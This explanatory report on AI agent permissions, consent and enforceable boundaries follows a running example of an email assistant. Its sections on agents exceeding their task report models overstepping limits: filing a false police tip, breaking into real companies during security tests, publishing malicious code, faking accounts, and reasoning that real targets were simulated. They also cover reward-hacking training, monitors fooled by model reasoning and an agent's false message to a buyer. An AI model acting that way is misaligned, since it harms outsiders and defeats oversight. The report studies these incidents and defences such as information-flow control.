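### Ending access without wrecking the work

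A permission can end at a set time, with a particular task, after a review, or as soon as someone revokes it. These methods affect unfinished work differently:

| Method | Effect on work in progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Stops partway if nobody renews the access | Automatic renewal can keep unwanted access alive |
| Task-bound token | Continues within the task's limits, but an unexpected step needs new approval | Someone has to define the task in advance |
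| Periodic review | Continues until the reviewer ends it, ideally at a convenient time | Unwanted access lasts until the next review |
| Immediate revocation | May stop halfway through | Someone has to know there is a reason to revoke |

Expiry works best against forgotten permissions. If a person had needed to renew SpyCloud's connection each year, it might have ended before the breach. Expiry protects much less against an active thief. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing its integrations' credentials weekly, but the attackers had spent less than a week in its records, and the final theft took minutes.

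A task-bound token would limit a thief to the access the current task needs. It suits Ruth's invoices, because each one has a known recipient and a clear end, but it suits a website chat agent less well, since that agent has to answer new customers for as long as the company uses it.

Periodic reviews should cover every permission, even those for tools that rarely change. Bharti tested a plan to recheck only the 5% of registry entries that had changed most often. It caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and no new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. That advice is for people who run security scanners, but a company reviewing its agents' tools faces much the same problem.

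Immediate revocation is the right response to a breach, though it can be disruptive. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce records, including those unrelated to Drift, then reconnected them one by one with new credentials. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft returned on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek, 18 days after the tokens were revoked.

An agent's harness can make revocation less disruptive by recording each completed step in a log the agent doesn't control. If Ruth withdraws access while her assistant is refiling a thousand messages, the assistant should stop before opening the next one. Ruth could then see from the log which messages had already moved, and finish or reverse the job without letting the assistant read any more of her mail.

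## Why do agents exceed their task when nobody attacks them?

An agent can overreach while its permissions are current, its instructions are still in view and nobody has tampered with what it reads. Four causes recur in the incidents of 2026, often in combination:

| Cause | How it could affect Ruth |
|---|---|
| An unclear task | She asks her assistant to "sort out" a double booking, and it cancels the appointment she wanted to keep |
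| A wrong belief about the environment | The assistant takes her real client list for a practice copy and deletes entries |
| Persistence when the permitted route fails | Her accountant's mailbox is full, so the assistant puts the invoice on a public file-sharing site |
| Training that rewards completion | The assistant earned rewards in training for finishing tasks, and few for reporting that it couldn't |

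Training also affects how a model responds to the other three. A model that has learned to accept failure is more likely to tell Ruth about the full mailbox.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page gave no description.

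The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). This gap may explain why the model treated filling in the form as allowed, but not why it posed as a witness, which most people would know not to do even without a rule against it.

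The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

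### Models told they were offline

In July, Anthropic had found more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

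Anthropic found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. The review had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

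The four incidents involved seven runs. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach an outside system, so these figures don't give the rate at which models overreach.

In each test, Anthropic meant to authorise an attack only on the fictional company:

| Model | What it took to be the case | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one was part of the exercise | It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account |
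| Claude Mythos 5 | The public internet was a simulation | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It was inside a replica of the internet, and the machines near its target were other competitors' targets | It broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
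| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside machines belonged to the exercise | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information |

Anthropic notified the affected parties and paused its security tests. Before resuming internal tests, it added software that blocks attempts to leave the test environment or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the run, and alerts a person. Under rules set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must now check that each task can be solved, cut off the internet by default, and tell the model which targets and actions are in scope.

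The new rules also require testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a working connection, it has to guess why the claim is false. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when a connection works.

### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told they were offline and appeared to believe it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

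The change came mainly from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. Researchers later showed the run's tool results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. The model could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

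The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. In about 88% of these replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from 11% without the signs. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

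Anthropic concluded that the model was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task and that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased or motivated reasoning. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was less certain than its writing implied, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it did not. They also replayed the run with extra information:

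| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

A clear limit made a difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. A better task description would therefore probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, though this is less certain for Mythos 5.

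### When the permitted route fails

Three of Anthropic's four incidents began after the model lost access to its target or failed to find the flag there. The internal research model lost its target machine when the test environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the public internet. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the harness stopped it from quitting, and it tried to quit seven more times during the run. It attacked a third party only after failing to quit.

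Anthropic tested whether an option to quit would have helped the internal research model. Researchers replayed its run with a new instruction that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment had failed. When the replay started from the model's discovery that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

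In the original run, the model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. That was partly luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, each lasting up to ten actions.

In OpenAI's incident, an agent also looked outside its test for a way to succeed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on CyberGym, a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. One agent entered an outside system because that system held information related to CyberGym, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since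 added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

Agents can also exceed their task when a practice environment fails to load. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice environments failed to load.

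The same pattern occurs in everyday work. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the machine's variables, which hold settings that programs need and often include passwords and access tokens, and it exposed live passwords. The assistant had read entire configuration files repeatedly across ten sessions.

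The assistant presumably treated finding the settings as part of the review. Its user would probably have preferred that it report the missing file. Replacing the exposed passwords fixes this leak, but if the new ones are stored in the same place, the assistant could expose them in its next session. A review rarely requires live passwords, so a developer can avoid the problem by keeping them off the machine where the assistant works.

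### What training rewards

Models learn much of their behaviour as agents through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training software rewards successful results. Some tasks reward cheating or are impossible to complete honestly. A model trained on such tasks can learn that getting around an obstacle brings more reward than reporting it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding cheating. To see what these faults can do, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. These results are good evidence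 that rewarding cheating can cause severe overreach, at least in a model trained on many faulty tasks.

It is harder to show that training caused the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found milder examples of biased reasoning during the model's training, but they became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not generally reward them. Researchers also found that Mythos 5 had occasionally justified reckless acts in training by reasoning, correctly, that the websites were simulated. A model that nearly always practises in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever the evidence is unclear.

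Anthropic identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

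The choice shows how commercial pressure can favour overreach. Training had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions. Ruth would probably prefer an assistant that asks fewer questions, until it guesses wrong about something that matters to her.

### Bad set-up or bad disposition?

Giving different models the same set-up is one way to separate the two explanations. Anthropic did this with simulated capture-the-flag tasks that the models could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. It also gave the models tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a closed test environment.

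| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the environment in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took harmful actions more than twice as often as any other model in the capture-the-flag tasks. The models should have behaved similarly if the set-up alone had caused the harm, so Mythos 5's disposition made a large difference. The tasks also had a stated scope, but this was not enough to restrain it.

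The absolute rates are less informative because another model ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model also correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Newer models may have done better because their training improved or because they recognised the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagree on which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

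The same model also behaves differently when its set-up changes. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run in which the model was about to cause harm, and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never without one. Anthropic had suggested in July that clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. The experiment only partly supports this, because the reminder's effect faded quickly once the model was pursuing its plan. The experiment also does not show how well a limit stated at the start would have worked.

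AISI's own incident is stronger evidence of a problem with disposition, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents were attempting a security challenge on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times in July. AISI reported that in 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 such actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

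In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It acknowledges that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

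*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain those attacks. Results for other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

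Anthropic's four incidents depended on both the open connection and the models' dispositions. A sealed environment would have prevented all four, and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it saw signs that it was harming outsiders. Ruth's assistant can't work in a sealed environment because it needs access to her real mailbox, so she depends much more on how it behaves when something goes wrong.

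### What carries over to ordinary use

The security tests differed from ordinary use. The models had instructions to attack a computer system, worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run, and lacked the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, would probably have stopped two. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. When refused, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the reviewer also refused.

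Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it. The model's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. This difference supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer.

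Some real users also use a model without the strongest filters, so the missing safeguards were not unique to the tests. Mythos 5 is available by invitation for defensive security work and lacks the filters built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The tendency to push past an obstacle carries over to other work. In Anthropic's simulations, most models sometimes tried to leave a closed environment during software tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip during a simple web task, and the assistant that exposed passwords was reviewing code.

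Such behaviour seems rare as a share of everything agents do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day could still have up to 100 cases daily. The true number may be higher, because a monitor can miss cases where the model gives a convincing excuse.

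Ruth can reduce the risk by telling her assistant what to do when it gets stuck, for example, "If you can't send the invoice by email, stop and tell me." The experiment with the internal research model suggests that permission to give up works best before an agent has started looking for another route. It involved one model and one run, so it can't show how well such an instruction would work for Ruth. But the instruction takes only a sentence to write, and at worst she will have to send an invoice herself.

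## Whose consent is needed besides the user's?

Other people wrote most of the text in Ruth's mailbox. When she lets an assistant read and send her email, she exposes the people who wrote to her, the people they mention, and the people who receive the replies, but only she agreed to this.

Suppose Ruth, Amira and six other friends are planning a dinner. Amira emails Ruth to say she can't come because her brother is in hospital after a breakdown. Before reading the email, Ruth tells her assistant, "Let everyone know who can't make it on Saturday, and why." The assistant tells the other six about Amira's brother. It had permission to read and send her email, and it did what she asked. If Ruth had written the message herself, she would probably have left the reason out.

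The assistant may also keep what it read. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to the memory of its new agent. Those people may never have used the agent and may not know that it holds anything about them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in 2004. It holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient's test results properly go to a specialist, for example, but sending them to the patient's employer would break the norms of medical care. The theory describes each flow by five parameters, and a change in any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable:

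| Parameter | Amira's email | The assistant's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Amira | The assistant, from Ruth's account |
| Recipient | Ruth | Six friends |
| Subject, the person the information is about | Amira's brother | Amira's brother |
| Type of information | His health | His health |
| Transmission principle, the terms on which it flows | In confidence, to explain an absence | As an announcement |

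The recipients and the terms changed. The assistant could have kept to the norms by also changing the type of information and writing only that Amira couldn't come.

A mail provider checks almost none of this, because Ruth's token specifies only an account and some operations. ConLeash, the software that turns approvals into limited rules, does record where data comes from, where it goes and how sensitive it is, but not whom it is about or on what terms someone shared it. Some other permission systems label data as private or public. Michael and Roesner found that users of these systems could often label their own requests but not outside data. In such a system, Ruth couldn't mark Amira's email as confidential.

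People often pass on their friends' news without asking. Contextual integrity doesn't require consent for each retelling, as long as it fits the norms. But while Ruth knows which news Amira would want to keep quiet, her assistant has to infer it from the text, and if it guesses wrong, it can send the news to many people at once.

The theory is harder to apply where no norms exist yet. At the Valencia workshop described by Jenkins and colleagues, some experts wanted to discard it for this reason. Others thought the basic idea was sound but people would have to apply it differently to agents. For email, the second view seems right, because norms about confidences are much older than agents. The sceptics have a better case when an agent infers something that nobody told it. In one of the workshop's examples, an assistant that schedules pet-care deliveries could reveal when a home is empty. The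 owner never shared that fact with anyone, so there is no original setting whose norms could apply.

### The keyboard buyer

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that the company said could negotiate on users' behalf (*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). Later that month, Toronto content creator Matt Robb let it sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026).

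*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot Robb posted of Muse's explanation. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb heard about all of it late that night.

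David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, first responded that in similar reports Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) cautioned at the time that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

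EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask for approval again before accepting an offer or letting a buyer come over. When he later reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the setting covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

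Singleton and Robb can both be right. The permission included sending the address, but Robb says his consent did not include a visit. He also says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

A private seller normally gives a buyer the address once they have agreed on a price and a time and the seller expects to be in. Sending an address to a buyer is ordinary, but Muse did it without meeting those conditions. The buyer also had reason to complain. He had agreed to come because he thought a seller was waiting, and Muse's false message may have kept him there for another 11 minutes.

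Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That rule would have prevented the visit, but possibly not the disclosure, because a buyer can ask where the keyboard is before agreeing to anything. A more fitting rule would separate the decisions:

- Muse may answer questions about the keyboard and name the neighbourhood.
- It asks Robb before accepting a price or a time.
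- It gives the address only to a buyer whose visit he has approved.
- It never tells anyone he is at home unless he has just confirmed it.

Robb would then have to answer two or three prompts per sale, far fewer than if every message needed approval. Muse already has some of the necessary controls. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and Muse is designed to ask before sensitive actions but not before lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. But "Allow Always" applied to all Marketplace replies, and a reply containing a home address is much riskier than one about the keyboard's condition.

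Meta's Muse agent may also have exposed private information about people outside the conversation. Montana's attorney general is leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse profiled users and showed some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). If the reports are correct, the user's permission could not have made those disclosures acceptable.

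### How consent spreads between agents

Most consent systems treat consent as a single event, in which a person agrees to something and the service does it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that this breaks down when an agent works through many steps and other agents. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider. When the booking fails, the agent tries elsewhere, but the first provider still has the address.

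The argument gets stronger when the recipients are agents that pass data on. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends her friends' phone numbers to three booking agents, each of those sends them to three more, and so on. After n rounds, the number of recipients is

3 + 3² + … + 3ⁿ = (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 3) / 2

After four rounds, 120 agents have the numbers, but Ruth approved only her own assistant. Each company may assume that the one before it had consent. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that consent without a clear scope can "propagate indefinitely" and draw people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorise.

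Developers can partly address this by giving each agent a narrower access token than the previous agent's. But a token only limits what an agent can fetch, so an agent that already has Amira's phone number can still pass it on after the token expires. The argument is stronger for copied data than for access to accounts. It is a forecast from an expert workshop, which did not measure how far data spreads in practice.

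Withdrawing consent has the same weakness. If Ruth changes her mind halfway through, another agent may carry on as though she hadn't. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

Jenkins and colleagues note that asking for consent at every step would probably fail because of approval fatigue. They suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. For highly sensitive decisions, it could require the user to prove their identity instead of just clicking yes. Neither proposal helps Amira's brother much, since the assistant would learn Ruth's wishes and check Ruth's identity.

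### Consent from a group

Jenkins and colleagues think an agent that acts for several people will need a procedure for group consent or negotiation. They don't specify one, and the obvious options suit different decisions.

A majority vote is a reasonable way for eight friends to choose a restaurant, but a bad way to decide whether to tell the restaurant about one friend's medical condition, because the other seven have no right to give that information away. Requiring everyone to agree protects each person but often blocks the group. If each of the eight would independently agree 90% of the time, all eight would agree only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

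It is often better for the assistant to ask each friend about their own details and send only the details of those who agree. With the same 90% chance, about seven of the eight people's details would be sent on average, and nobody could veto the sharing of anyone else's. Asking separately doesn't work for information that concerns several people at once, such as a group photo or the news that two of the friends have separated.

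It also doesn't help bystanders, who are affected by an agent they never deal with. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should count for them. Asking bystanders for consent can itself do harm. If Ruth's assistant wrote to Amira's brother for permission to mention his illness, he would learn that Amira had told Ruth about it. The assistant should leave the illness out, and it needs a good default to do so because there is nobody it can sensibly ask.

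### The European legal test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Robb lives in Canada, so the GDPR probably doesn't govern his case, but his "Allow Always" setting shows how the test would apply to an agent:

| Requirement | Robb's consent |
|---|---|
| Freely given | Probably met, since he could have answered buyers himself |
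| Specific | Doubtful, since one setting covered both answering questions and sending his address |
| Informed | Doubtful, since he says he learned what the template contained only afterwards |
| Unambiguous | Met for replies, which he chose to allow, but not clearly for a visit |
| As easy to withdraw as to give | Probably met for future replies, though the buyer still has the address |

The last requirement is hard for any agent with a memory to meet. According to Sataua, users of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but they have to make a separate request to delete what the agent has already received. Amira can't turn off anything in Ruth's assistant. The GDPR gives her a right to request deletion in some circumstances, but she would first have to know that the assistant held information about her.

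Under the GDPR, a company can process someone's personal data without consent if a contract with that person requires it, or if the company has a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh. Amira has no contract with the assistant's developer, so the developer would probably have to rely on legitimate interest for most of her data. The rules are stricter for information about her brother's illness because it is health data.

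Ruth is exempt when she uses the assistant for purely personal or household purposes. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant, or Ruth's emails with her clients. The law therefore places most of the responsibility for Amira's privacy on a company that Amira did not choose.

European regulators' main guidelines on consent date from 2020, before agents like Muse existed. Jenkins and colleagues think the relevant law exists but fits agents badly. The EU AI Act, for instance, assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but several companies may have supplied parts of one agent. A person whose data has leaked may have trouble finding out which company was responsible.

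### Entering a website whose owner objects

Ruth can let an agent use her account with a shop, but the shop may not want agents on its website. Amazon is suing Perplexity, whose AI agent shops for users, over this issue. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

Amazon won a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from buying things on Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August 2026. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's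 AI shopping agent*, 2026). It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The suit continues, and the August ruling settled only the temporary order.

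The case for the user is that Ruth has an account and is allowed to shop with it. A shop doesn't choose which browser she uses, and an agent that fills her basket is arguably just a more capable browser. If shops could exclude such agents, they could also exclude tools that compare their prices with a competitor's.

The case for requiring the owner's consent is that Ruth can delegate only authority she has. A shop that admits customers on condition that they don't use automated agents has not given her the authority to send one. The shop also bears some of the risk, because it has to deal with mistaken orders and may be unable to tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

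The two sides disagree about whether an agent is Ruth's tool or a separate party she is letting in, and whether a shop's conditions can decide the matter. The answer may depend on where the agent runs. Muse and OpenAI's dots run on dedicated cloud computers, so it is less obvious that the user is accessing the site than it would be with software on her own laptop. Both companies in the lawsuit also have commercial motives, since Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant and Perplexity wants its users to shop through its product.

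A preliminary ruling on hacking laws can't establish Rijo's claim that no statute lets retailers bar the agent traffic they now face, and a retailer that can't sue under those laws may still be able to block an agent technically. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from its AI assistant, Muse, then blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Other sellers have chosen to allow Muse, which can buy from all Shopify stores (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon*).

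While the law is unsettled, an agent that runs into such a block should tell its user and stop. Ruth can place the order herself in a few minutes. If the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser to get through, she could lose her account for something she didn't know it had done.

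## Which boundaries can be enforced outside the model?

A developer can tell a coding agent never to publish a package, or can set a permission rule that blocks the publishing command. The model usually follows the instruction. The harness enforces the permission rule deterministically, meaning it applies the rule whatever the model has read or decided, so an injected email or a careless summary cannot remove it.

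Few written rules have a matching control outside the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never", and a model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages against the controls that Claude Code documents. Only 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Looser standards raised the figure to about 16%.

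A team may enforce some of these rules with its own scripts, which Yan did not examine. The extraction also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. But developers aren't shown which rules the software enforces, and they can't tell from the wording, because rules with "never" and rules with "must" look equally firm.

The unmatched rules show why policies for fixed code have to be exact. Claude Code can block "rails credentials" because that is one command. It cannot enforce "never commit secrets" without added software, because its permission rules match commands and file paths, not file contents. A rule to publish only when making a release depends on the circumstances, so blocking publication would also stop real releases. Other rules depend on where data came from or whether someone approved its use. A second model can judge such cases, though it will make some errors,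 or the fixed code can be given more information.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along whenever a program copies or combines it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system from Microsoft called FIDES. Each item gets a trust label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. When the software combines two items, the result is untrusted if either one was, and only people on both lists may read it:

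(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is the trust label and R the set of permitted readers. In the case of the stranger who wanted Ruth's tax documents, the labels could look like this:

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request for a summary of her mail | Trusted | Anyone |
| Her tax documents | Trusted | Ruth, her accountant |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | Ruth, the stranger |
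| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | Ruth |

The last row is strict because nobody can reliably tell which part of the context window influenced a model's output. The output, including the model's choice of its next tool call, therefore takes the combined label of everything in the window.

Fixed code compares these labels with a policy before each call. A call that changes something important may run only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. A call that sends data may run if it meets that condition, or if every recipient is already a permitted reader. When the model tries to send the tax documents to the stranger, the context is untrusted and the stranger is not a permitted reader, so the code blocks the call. If Ruth herself asks the assistant to send them to a mortgage broker, the context is trusted and the call runs.

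Applied this simply, the policy also blocks much legitimate work. When the assistant searches for the plumber's invoice, the plumber's email enters the context window and makes it untrusted. The accountant was not a recipient of that email, so the code blocks the assistant from forwarding the invoice, even though Ruth asked it to.

### Keeping the text away from the planner

FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions:

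1. The planning model calls the search tool to find the plumber's invoice.
2. Fixed code stores the untrusted parts of the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model calls the sending tool with the accountant's address and the name of the variable.
4. The code checks the labels, puts the real contents in place of the name, and sends the email.

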